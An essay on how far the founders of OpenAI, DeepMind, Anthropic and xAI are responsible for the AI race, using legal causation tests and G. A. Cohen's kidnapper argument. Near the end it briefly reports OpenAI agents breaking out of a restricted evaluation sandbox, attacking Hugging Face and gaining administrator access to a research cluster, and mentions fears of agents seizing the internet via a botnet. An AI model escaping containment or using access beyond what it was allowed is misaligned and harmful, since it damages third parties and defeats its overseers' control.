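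Williams didn't think success would give the painter's family any reason to forgive him. The founders have put far more people at risk than the painter did, and few of those people agreed to it. A man who drives home drunk does wrong when he starts the car, and arriving safely doesn't excuse him. A doctor who prescribes the best available drug does nothing wrong, even if the patient has an allergy that no test could have found.

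The forfeiture argument depends on the claim that the founders did wrong, so it makes sense to judge them as we judge the driver and the doctor, on the evidence they had or should have looked for. The outcome may affect what they owe other people, but it doesn't change whether their decision was careless.

By this standard, it's hard to call DeepMind's founders reckless, because they had little reason to expect that a small company in London would set off a race. But they also had little evidence that anyone else was close to building AGI, which weakens any claim that it would have been built anyway.

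Altman and Musk had a rival in mind from the beginning and should have expected it to fight back. They thought with some care about who would control the technology, but much less about how a second laboratory would affect the first. The emails released so far are selective, and the founders may have had long conversations that nobody wrote down. Still, even if they were sincere about the danger, they look negligent on the written record about the race they were starting.

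Amodei had thought about the race more than the other leaders had, and had tried to get OpenAI to prevent it. That gives Anthropic the strongest defence of the four companies, but it also makes his decision harder to excuse if the defence fails. The defence depends on whether he had good grounds in 2021 to expect rivals to copy Anthropic's precautions more than its speed. The evidence he now offers, about recruits and rival companies, comes from the years since. At the time he had mainly his experience at OpenAI, where, by Alexander's account, the people who wanted to win had usually beaten the people who wanted to be careful. He could reasonably take this as a reason to leave, but it was also some evidence of how any company, including one he started, would behave under competition.

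xAI has the weakest case. By 2023 the risks of a race were a matter of public debate, and Musk had signed a letter about them. His worry about a single dominant company was a decent argument for creating a rival to Google in 2015, but by the time he launched xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all competing, and a further laboratory could do much less to prevent a monopoly. His remaining argument was that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking," which is a hypothesis about how to design a model. He could have paid researchers to test it on small models before building a company to compete with OpenAI.

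## How much of the competitive pressure the founders caused

Amodei admitted in November that being ahead accelerates the field, and no other AI founder could plausibly claim to have added nothing to the race. The dispute is about how much they added. If Google, the Chinese government and faster chips would have produced much the same race without the founders, their contribution hardly matters.

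Competitive pressure is what a company would lose by slowing down, such as customers, staff and investors who would leave for a rival. Technical progress can happen without adding to this pressure. For example, publishing a better way to train models speeds everyone up but doesn't necessarily make anyone afraid to stop. A hit product can create that fear even if it contains little new science. The founders contributed to both technical progress and competitive pressure, at different times.

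### Tests of contribution

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. The test fails when several causes would each have been enough to cause the harm. The 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot a third person at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither huntsman made a difference, yet both are responsible for his death.

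The legal scholar Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a test that handles this case. He built on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts. An act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning that some of the conditions actually present were together enough to produce the harm, and would not have been enough without the act. With $a$ for the act, $S$ for the set and $E$ for the harm:

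$$a \in S, \qquad S \Rightarrow E, \qquad S \setminus \{a\} \not\Rightarrow E$$

Together, the first huntsman's bullet and the victim's position were enough to kill the victim, but the position alone was not. The same is true of the second huntsman's bullet, so both men caused the death.

The test also covers cases in which no single cause is enough. Suppose three factories dump waste into a river, and the waste from any two would kill the fish. No factory is necessary, because the other two would have killed the fish anyway. But each is a necessary part of a pair that was enough to kill them. Courts hold people liable in cases of this kind, according to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

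Critics of Wright's test point out that human decisions, unlike chemical reactions, don't follow settled patterns. A chief executive who hears a rumour about a rival may or may not launch a product. Some theorists therefore ask only whether an act was a substantial factor, which allows for degrees. This is close to the standard in the International Law Commission's commentary on necessity. But it is hard to judge how substantial a factor was without some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

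A founder might also say that nobody forced his rivals to hurry. The law sometimes releases a person from responsibility when someone else's free and seriously wrongful act comes between his act and the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several conditions for this, including that the second person did not act from a motive the first supplied. A company that rushes because of a competitor's launch doesn't meet this condition.

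Hastening a harm also counts as causing it, just as someone who shoots a man with a week to live has killed him. Amodei fears that AI will advance faster than the work of making it safe, so a founder who brought the race forward by a year may have done serious damage even if the race was certain to happen.

### Early scaling research at OpenAI

Several of Anthropic's founders did their most influential work before Anthropic existed. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), some of them noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. In 2019, at OpenAI, several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computation and data. They then led the effort to train GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, which was ten times as many as any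 comparable earlier language model.

The journalist Karen Hao describes the decision in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 history of OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, when researchers considered a project large if it used a few dozen. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand on one model. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and delay its release, and the other leaders backed him.

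Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Facebook asked their own leaders to do the same, but their leaders did not agree until ChatGPT came out. So GPT-3 sped up research and showed competitors what to copy, but it put little pressure on their executives.

It is harder to say what would have happened without Amodei's group. He told Fortune (2023) that "we were among the first believers" in the idea that models keep improving with more computation. He meant this as a credit to his colleagues, but it weakens the defence that somebody else was about to do the same thing. Hao found that no other company or investor committed money on OpenAI's scale until after ChatGPT, which is good evidence that OpenAI made large language models arrive sooner. We can't tell how much sooner, since Google had the money, the chips and the underlying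 design, and might have decided to invest on that scale in 2023 or 2024 for its own reasons.

### ChatGPT and the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but Amodei decided not to release it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. According to The Decoder, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for waiting and criticized the hype around ChatGPT.

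A Reuters investigation, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) and also by Inside Retail, complicates this story. OpenAI had its own chat projects and at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to release one quickly. One person told the reporters that the message suddenly became "we got to ship this in two weeks." OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

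In 2026 Amodei said that because Anthropic had waited, "probably the world gained a few months," as NDTV reports. His estimate is about right if the alternative was releasing Claude in the summer of 2022, since ChatGPT appeared roughly three months after he decided not to. But if Anthropic had never existed, there would have been no rumour, and OpenAI might have waited until March.

| What might have happened | When the chatbot race starts |
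|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude as soon as it can | Late summer 2022 |
| Anthropic holds Claude back (the actual history) | November 30, 2022 |
| Anthropic never exists | Perhaps March 2023 |

By this estimate, Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by about three months, but the company's existence still brought it forward by three or four months. Amodei compares what he did with what he could have done once he had a chatbot. The forfeiture argument is about how much competitive pressure the founders added by entering, so the relevant comparison is with a world without Anthropic.

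The dates are uncertain. The account of Altman's decision relies on anonymous sources, March was only one option, and OpenAI might have launched early for another reason. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, they might also have helped it finish a chatbot sooner.

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is much better documented. Management declared a "code red," and chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned teams to build competing products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, which summarizes *New York Times* reporting. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6 (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis responded to ChatGPT by saying "This is war" (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes how DeepMind, which for years had faced no pressure to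 add to Google's profits, became central to Google's products.

Pichai has since said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If so, OpenAI brought the race forward only slightly. But Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready, and he conceded that its chatbot still had many problems. Much of the pressure also came from the surprise of OpenAI's launch. If Google had launched a chatbot in its own time, OpenAI would have been worried, but Google wouldn't have panicked about its search business.

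Even if Pichai is right, OpenAI still caused what followed. Suppose one person poisons a man, and another fatally wounds him before the poison takes effect. The law treats the wound as the cause of death, even though the poison would soon have killed him. Similarly, ChatGPT set off Google's scramble, even if Claude or a Google product would have set off a similar one by the summer.

### Anthropic's move to the frontier

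Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. The implied policy was to stay close enough to the frontier to do useful safety research without advancing it.

A year later Anthropic was selling access to Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable public system of its time, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The company's conduct no longer matched the reason it had given for its earlier restraint.

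Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have influenced each other. Inside Retail reports that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models in late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. In late 2025, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena compares AI models, said that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa."

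This is the evidence behind Amodei's admission. The admission is credible because an executive has little to gain by inventing a fault in his own strategy, but he didn't estimate how much Anthropic accelerated the field. His reasoning implies that the effect was small while the company was catching up and larger once it led. That fits the record, except that in November 2022, when Anthropic had no product on the market, a rumour about the company was apparently enough to hurry OpenAI.

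The companies also compete for people. Altman thought DeepMind made counteroffers in 2015 "to try to kill" OpenAI, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and seven more of its staff soon joined them. By December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or Thinking Machines, a company started by OpenAI's former technology chief. These moves don't increase the total number of researchers, but they spread ideas between companies. Hao says that when Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, he brought a memo arguing for larger language models. The risk of departures also makes it harder to slow down, because ambitious staff may leave a company that falls behind.

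The need to raise money may matter even more. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that frontier models would soon cost about $1 billion and then perhaps $10 billion. A company that needs ten times as much for its next model has to convince investors that it is winning. In December 2025 Goldman reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. Altman had just declared a code red of his own over Google's Gemini 3, and had postponed OpenAI's advertising plans to focus on improving ChatGPT. The following June, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI did the same a week later.

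The pressure has limits. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, Axios reports. But it released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, but later that month Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

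### Causes the founders did not control

The founders can point to several other causes of the race, most importantly Google's earlier work. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly every modern large language model, and published it in 2017 for anyone to use. Before ChatGPT, most people considered Google the world leader in AI research. No founder of OpenAI or Anthropic was responsible for any of this. But OpenAI later published research of its own, including its papers on scaling laws and GPT-3.

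Cheaper chips explain less than one might expect. Anthropic says that the computation going into the largest models was growing tenfold each year, with a doubling time seven times faster than Moore's Law. If chips improve at the pace of Moore's Law, doubling every two years, they get about 1.4 times better each year. Since

$$10 \approx 1.4 \times 7$$

the other factor of seven has to come from somewhere else, mainly from using more chips for longer. This is a rough estimate, because chips designed for AI have improved faster than chips in general. Still, better hardware made large models possible, while the speed of the increase depended heavily on how much people chose to spend.

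Rivalry between states is now a powerful cause of the competitive pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Americans that they can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Hassabis has described AI as arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, with geopolitical rivalry adding to the competition (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

But the Chinese effort was partly a response to OpenAI. Hao writes that after GPT-3, the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large language models as one project among many. Chinese companies and investors began to fund enormous models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. A Chinese researcher told her that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for. American companies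 therefore helped to start the Chinese competition that an American founder may cite as a reason to continue, though stopping now wouldn't make it go away.

Anthropic's leaders have also encouraged the United States to compete. Jack Clark, one of the founders, said at a forum in the US Capitol that underestimating China on AI would be "a chronically stupid thing" and asked the government to invest in computing infrastructure. But Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which, if they work, slow a competitor and leave American companies with less to fear.

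### A race between three companies

Each company at the frontier can say that leaving the race would change little because the others would carry on. This can be true of every company even if together they produce nearly all the competitive pressure.

Suppose three equally strong companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are racing, and the present level of competitive pressure is 100. All the numbers are invented.

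| Companies still racing | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|
| All three | 100 |
| Any two | 92 |
| Any one | 30 |
| None | 10 |

The remaining 10 points come from governments and smaller developers. Each company mainly fears its closest rival, so pressure barely falls when one company leaves, but falls steeply when a second leaves and the last company has no equal rival.

Alder's chief executive says that if her company quit, the pressure would fall only from 100 to 92. She is right, and the heads of Birch and Cedar can truthfully say the same. These separate reductions add up to 24 points, but if all three companies quit together, the pressure would fall by 90. Under the but-for test, nobody is responsible for the other 66 points, even though the three companies produced them.

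Now suppose that once the pressure reaches 80, no company dares to delay a release for another month of safety testing. Any two companies are enough to keep the pressure above 80, but one alone is not. As with the factories on the river, no single company is necessary for the effect, but each is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient for it, so each helps to cause the rushed releases.

Wright's test says who is a cause but not how much each one contributed. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a method for sharing out a joint result, which is to average what each participant adds over every order in which they could arrive. The first company raises the pressure from 10 to 30, the second raises it to 92, and the third to 100. Since the companies are identical, each one's share is

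$$\frac{20 + 62 + 8}{3} = 30$$

The three shares add up to 90, so nothing is left over. If Alder is deciding whether to quit and nobody will follow, the relevant figure is 8. If a critic wants to know how much of the race Alder is responsible for, 30 is a much fairer figure. If the three chief executives are discussing a joint agreement, the relevant figure is 90.

Courts often go further than Shapley and let a victim recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. This protects the victim when another can't pay, but it doesn't mean each is to blame for all of it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates what caused a harm from who is responsible and who should pay. An innocent founder and a reckless one could each have a share of 30 but deserve very different criticism.

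The example also shows that a founder who adds little to the race can make it much harder for anyone else to end. If Cedar was the last to arrive, its founder can say that she raised the pressure by only 8 points. But before she came, either Alder or Birch could have cut the pressure by about two-thirds, from 92 to 30, by quitting. Now neither can reduce it much by leaving alone.

Whether "our exit would change little" is true also depends on nobody following. If Alder quit and its example persuaded Birch to quit too, the pressure would fall from 100 to 30. Critics who want Anthropic to pause alone are betting that its example would persuade others to do the same.

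### Which leaders contributed most

Altman probably contributed more to the pressure than any other founder. He ordered the hurried launch of ChatGPT, which led to Google's code red and the surge of Chinese investment. He also ran OpenAI while it trained GPT-3. Even if this brought the race forward by only a year or so, it was a substantial contribution by ordinary standards.

I would put Amodei second. He led much of the work on GPT-3, then started a company that may have hastened ChatGPT and has put strong competitive pressure on OpenAI since late 2025. He might come first in a ranking by effect on technical progress instead of competitive pressure. But the evidence doesn't show how much he contributed to scaling compared with colleagues such as Ilya Sutskever, who championed large models, and Alec Radford, who developed the first GPT.

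Musk and Hassabis are harder to place. Musk helped found OpenAI and urged it to beat DeepMind, so he shares responsibility for much of what OpenAI did later, though he left more than four years before ChatGPT. The accounts of code reds and hurried launches don't mention any company speeding up because of his company xAI. Like Cedar's, xAI's main effect may have been to make it harder for the others to stop.

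Hassabis's company, DeepMind, gave OpenAI's founders a rival to fear, though mostly by doing good research. In *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Dubach quotes him as saying he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and worked on more scientific projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. His record before ChatGPT is consistent with that. Afterwards he helped lead Google's response, and by late 2025 his lab's model was strong enough to alarm OpenAI. Pichai shares responsibility for that response, since he reassigned the teams.

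Public evidence can't settle whether Google or Anthropic has added more pressure since then. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he described the contest as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but Altman's code red was about Google. Journalists also hear about emergencies more often than about ordinary budget meetings, where a company may decide to double its spending on chips.

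## What founders may ask of others and what they owe

A founder who contributed heavily to the race may still be right that no good option is left, since that depends on what the options are. But the founder's past conduct also affects whether they can decently say so to the people at risk and expect patience or trust in return. Philosophers call this entitlement "standing", and someone can lack it even when their plea is true.

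### The kidnapper's argument

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a memorable example in lectures at Stanford University. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, sets out an argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return the child unless the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

There are reasons against paying, such as the risk of encouraging other kidnappers, but suppose the child's safety outweighs them. A police negotiator can then make this argument to the parents with a clear conscience. If the kidnapper makes it, the argument is just as sound, but he disgraces himself by making it. He is the reason the second premise is true, and he could make it false by letting the child go.

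The kidnapper causes the fact he appeals to, so the parents can ask him to justify doing so, and he can't. This fault is different from hypocrisy. Cohen also mentions a boss who routinely evades tax and scolds an employee for taking petty cash. The boss does much the same thing as the employee, but he doesn't make the employee steal.

Cohen used the kidnapper to criticize a common argument about tax. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, the British chancellor, cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Supporters of such cuts said talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, and that this makes the poor better off. Cohen did not dispute the facts. He imagined rich managers making this argument to poor people. The poor could ask why the managers would work less at 60%, when they would still be much better off than the poor. The managers can't reply that the inequality is necessary,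 because they themselves "make it necessary."

Cohen therefore proposed the interpersonal test. An argument for a policy passes only if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other member. An argument can still pass when the speaker's own behaviour makes one of its premises true, provided the speaker can justify that behaviour. For example, if an overworked surgeon's life would be miserable at her present pace on lower pay, Cohen accepts that as a good justification.

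An argument can fail the test and still give people a reason to act. The parents should probably pay, and the poor may be wise to accept low taxes if the rich really would work less. But the argument doesn't justify the whole arrangement, because nobody has justified the behaviour that makes the payment or the tax cut necessary.

### "Our rivals will race anyway"

AI leaders often defend racing with an argument of this kind:

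1. If others are going to build powerful AI, a careful company should be among the leaders.
2. Our rivals are going to build it whatever we do.
3. So our company should race, and the public should accept it.

A founder doesn't make the second premise true in the way the kidnapper does, because the rivals would probably carry on without him. Suppose there are three companies, and let $r_i$ mean that company $i$ races. Each founder's premise, $P_i$, is about the other two:

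$$P_1 = r_2 \wedge r_3, \qquad P_2 = r_1 \wedge r_3, \qquad P_3 = r_1 \wedge r_2$$

A founder's own racing doesn't appear in his own premise, but it appears in both of the others. Each founder can truthfully say that he is only responding to his rivals, yet the three of them together make all three premises true. (If one company's exit would persuade the others to stop, each founder would also make his own premise true.)

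Cohen faced the same complication, since no single rich person makes it true that the rich would work less. He compared such a person to a member of a large band of kidnappers, who could truthfully say that changing his mind would make little difference. That doesn't entitle the kidnapper to tell the parents that their only hope is to pay "us." Cohen thought that such a person might be less responsible than someone who acts alone, but that he still couldn't say the result had nothing to do with him.

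The comparison leaves out a founder's main defence. Suppose one member of the band stays only because he thinks the others would hurt the child if he left. He feeds her and talks the others out of violence. If her parents ask why he is still there, he has an answer, though they will want to know whether it is true and why he joined. A founder has a similar answer if his company makes the race safer than it would otherwise be. Cohen's test therefore lets founders mention their rivals but also requires them to justify their own racing. They can't do that by citing their rivals again, because the rivals cite them as the reason for racing too.

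The British academics in another of Cohen's examples avoid this demand by arguing for higher pay on the grounds that "Academics will go abroad," when they mean that they would go themselves. AI leaders do something similar when they say that AI is coming. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless." Powerful AI may well be coming regardless of what Anthropic does, but the claim would be false if all the leading companies made it together.

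A founder might also say he is unable to slow down, because his investors and staff would leave. Inability is a real defence on Cohen's view, since people don't make a premise true if they could not have made it false. Cohen thought the rich could work just as hard at the higher tax rate and were merely unwilling. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that some people can do their best only with a particular incentive, like a runner who needs competition to reach his fastest times. Cohen conceded that he had not ruled this out. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a six-week delay in November, so its leaders were evidently able to slow down a little. It is much less certain that they could survive a year's pause.

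A founder also can't defend himself by saying that anyone in his position would do the same. Cohen thought a slave need not be impressed when his master says that the slave would have kept slaves too if he had been born a slaveholder. The master may be right, but that doesn't justify what he does.

The justification founders need to give also depends on their audience. Cohen imagined Soviet generals telling Lithuania's leaders to give up independence because the army would otherwise intervene and cause bloodshed. The Lithuanians could reply that the generals should stay out because Lithuania would persist, so intervening would cause bloodshed. If each side accepts that it owes the other a justification, each has to explain why the other shouldn't carry out its threat, rather than treat its own threat as something outside its control. Rival AI companies could make the same arguments to each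 other. The public can't reply this way because most people at risk have no AI company they could offer to stop.

### Critics of the pacing calls

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Some commentators objected to Amodei himself as much as to his proposal. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) wrote that executives such as Altman and Amodei talk as though they were "passive witnesses" to a danger that someone else should prevent. He thought their demands for national and global rules distracted from what they could do themselves, and that if Amodei believed AI companies must slow down, he should start with his own.

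Amodei has since done some of this by delaying Anthropic's next generation of models for six weeks. The delay is short, but it improves his standing because he is now asking rivals for something his own company has begun to do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is kinder about Amodei's motives but just as sceptical of his plan. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, and he agrees that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. But he thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." He also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

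Karpf's most useful criticism is of Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. He replies that banks have supervisors only because governments require them, and that the supervisors are effective because governments can impose heavy fines. He expects that without that threat, the evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its fraud came to light. He points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for those jobs, and evaluators who earn the same will depend on people with a stake in Anthropic.

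Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would rely on liability to slow AI companies down. He argues that if governments held the companies liable when their products hack websites, and strictly enforced the law, the companies would slow down to avoid ruinous fines.

In November Amodei outlined legislation covering embedded evaluators, audits and speed limits, which partly addresses the complaint that evaluators have no legal force behind them. The proposal doesn't address Karpf's objection to letting the industry shape its own regulation. But a rule can be good even if the company that suggested it benefits from it. Legislators can check whom the rule helps and add penalties that no company would ask for.

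None of these criticisms shows that the warning is wrong, and Karpf doesn't think it is. A kidnapper can help the parents by stating his terms, as Cohen noticed, because they may not otherwise know how to get their child back. He should still be ashamed to say it, but keeping quiet would sometimes do more harm. Kampmark reports Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months AI agents could seize the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Someone who runs an AI company and believes this ought to say so, and other people should judge the claim on the evidence.

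A speaker's interests can still affect how much people believe him. Barrett cites the columnist Brian Merchant, who thinks executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors and customers. Kampmark suspected that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's essay a few days later were part of a coordinated campaign. Coxon has at least stopped training models, so nobody can answer his warning by asking why he still trains them.

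Leaders' standing matters more when they ask to be trusted than when they only warn people. A claim that agents may take over the internet needs evidence about agents, but a leader who asks to help design the rules also needs to give evidence that he would accept a rule that hurt his own company. Karpf's complaints are directly relevant to such a request.

### Why tragedy asks more than a dilemma

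A founder who calls his choice tragic is making a claim about himself as well as his options. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse judges actions mainly by what a virtuous person would do, and defines a tragic dilemma as one from which a virtuous person cannot emerge with her life unmarred.

In a case from Bernard Williams, an army commander is about to have twenty innocent people shot, but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one himself. Suppose Jim ought to accept. Hursthouse would say that he makes the right decision and deserves no blame, but that what he does may be too terrible to call right or good. It will haunt him for the rest of his life. A tragic dilemma therefore need not be a strict moral dilemma, since one option can be better than the other, but it must involve a good person whom the choice damages.

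This differs from Walzer's view that the politician who orders torture is guilty. It also leaves a puzzle. If Jim is blameless, it is unclear what kind of terrible thing he has done, or why we shouldn't say that he acted well in dreadful circumstances. Van Zyl examines this puzzle in *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* and concludes that we should say he acted well. Her argument would help a founder who is in a terrible position through no fault of his own.

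Hursthouse offers little comfort to people whose own wrongdoing put them in a dilemma. Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, quotes her description of someone who protests that he now wants to do what is right and start afresh. She answers, "I should have thought of that before," and adds that "remorse and guilt are my portion." A founder who did wrong by entering the race could still face a terrible choice today, but on Hursthouse's account he couldn't present it as the misfortune of a good person, because he brought it on himself.

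Kawall thinks this is too harsh as a general rule. He imagines Henri, a petty criminal whose gang orders him to guard a kidnapped family that it plans to kill. Henri didn't know the gang would go so far, and he risks his life to help the family escape. Kawall thinks he deserves great praise, even though no virtuous person would have been in his position. By contrast, nobody would call Javier a hero if he got drunk while he was supposed to be watching children in a swimming pool, and woke just in time to save one from drowning.

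To tell such cases apart, Kawall suggests looking at how directly people caused the situation and how serious their earlier fault was compared with the danger. If you insult a rude stranger and he pulls out a gun, you started the trouble, but you were extremely unlucky. If you then talk him into surrendering, you have done something excellent.

For a founder whose only fault was some carelessness about how rivals would react, as for the shopper, the danger is much larger than the fault. But the shopper had no reason to expect a gun, while several founders were already warning about powerful AI when they started their companies, and some had a particular rival in mind. If those founders were at fault, they are closer to Javier, who knew what he was there to prevent, and they can't blame much of what followed on bad luck.

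The founder's attitude matters too. *Tragic Dilemmas and Virtue*, a doctoral dissertation in Christian ethics, argues that people remain responsible for the harm they do in tragic dilemmas, but are less culpable if they act with "repugnance of the will." Jim would meet this condition, but a founder who is proud of his company and eager to train the next model would not, even if he was right to train it. Amodei says the question of whether to work on AI is haunting, but he is describing a risky project he believes in, which is not much like Jim's predicament.

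### Regret, guilt and paying a price

A founder who was right to enter the race may still have helped make the world more dangerous in some respects. Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what people feel about harm they caused, whether or not they were at fault. A bystander can be very sorry that a child has died under a car. The driver feels something different because he caused the death, and he may want to do something for the family. Guilt also implies that he did wrong.

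Agent-regret explains why something would be missing if Bill, the careful driver who killed a boy on a sled, showed no more concern than a bystander. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bill says that the death was terrible but that he has nothing to feel guilty about and owes the parents no apology. He may be right that he isn't guilty, but it is hard to imagine a person being so detached. Similarly, a founder who can prove that entering was justified shouldn't talk about the faster race as though he had only watched it happen.

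Walzer wanted guilty leaders to do more than feel bad. He was drawn to *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian revolutionaries who kill an official and believe they must die for it. In Walzer's reading, they accept a definite penalty for a definite crime. Politicians rarely do, because nobody has the authority to punish them, so like the suffering servant they are left to set their own penance.

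It would be unjust to fine founders for starting companies when the law allowed it. Karpf's liability rules would make companies pay for specific harms their products cause from now on, which is valuable, but they wouldn't make anyone pay for having entered the race. If founders owe anything for that, they will have to pay it voluntarily or through political agreement.

### Four possible debts

What founders owe depends partly on whether it was wrong to enter the race. This rough comparison covers a founder whose company added substantially to it.

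| Possible debt | If entering was right | If entering was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Say how the company has added to the danger | Also say that founding it was a mistake |
| Extra cost | Pay a share that reflects the company's contribution | Pay more than that share |
| Repair | Help the people it has harmed, as Bill might | Compensate them for a wrong |
| Control | Give the people at risk a say in the next decision | Also accept that others have reason to distrust the founder's judgment |

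An admission of fault would help the public decide how far to trust a founder's next judgment. If he now thinks he was wrong to expect a new company to make AI safer, people should know this before he tells them that a more powerful model will. But a founder who has good reason to think he was right to enter would be lying if he admitted fault. A founder can also apologize without giving anything up, and Walzer was suspicious of leaders who make a show of their suffering.

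In November, Amodei admitted that Anthropic had made "many mistakes," but he didn't name any of them in that passage. He was admitting faults in how he ran the race, not in joining it. He may be right to stop there, since Anthropic has the best case for having entered. But he could still say which of its releases he thinks hurried other companies, and by how much. That would be more useful than a general confession, and he wouldn't have to believe that founding Anthropic was wrong.

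Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It says that competition, limited time and immature science shape what Anthropic does, but that "we take full responsibility for our actions regardless." It also acknowledges that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with the company's strategy.

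However, Anthropic describes competition as part of a "non-ideal environment," and it is itself part of that environment for OpenAI and Google. A company can take responsibility for how it acts in a race without taking responsibility for its part in creating the race. The passage ends with an apology to Claude that applies if Claude has interests that matter morally and Anthropic is "contributing unnecessarily" to burdens on it. The question that Cohen's poor person put to the rich also applies to the word "unnecessarily." If a burden is necessary only because companies are competing, a company that chose to compete has helped to make it necessary. The apology is not addressed to the people AI puts at risk, although this is less surprising in a document written mainly for Claude.

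If three quarries strip a hillside and the town below has to build a flood wall, the quarries should pay more towards it than the bakery does. Founders could likewise pay more than other people for testing, defences and the costs of slowing down. But a company that spends heavily on safety may lose its place to one that doesn't. The revenue and lead that Amodei says Anthropic has given up would count as a real contribution, though founders could also contribute in ways that wouldn't weaken a careful company. They could give away personal wealth, for example, without reducing the chips available to its safety team.

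Repair is easiest when there is an identifiable victim. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of a restricted environment for a cybersecurity evaluation, and Kampmark adds that they went on to gain administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI owes Hugging Face help with the damage, whether or not its founders were right to start the company. People can owe something even when they have wronged nobody. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coach rightly picks one player over another, then encourages the disappointed player and helps her improve.

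The effects of a faster race are much harder to repair. Nobody knows which later accidents it will have caused, and some harms would be irreparable. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that violating certain moral requirements imposes losses that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can offset. If a company's work led to mass deaths, its cures for diseases would not make amends to the people who died. This gives founders a reason to spend more on preventing such harm now, instead of planning to make up for it later.

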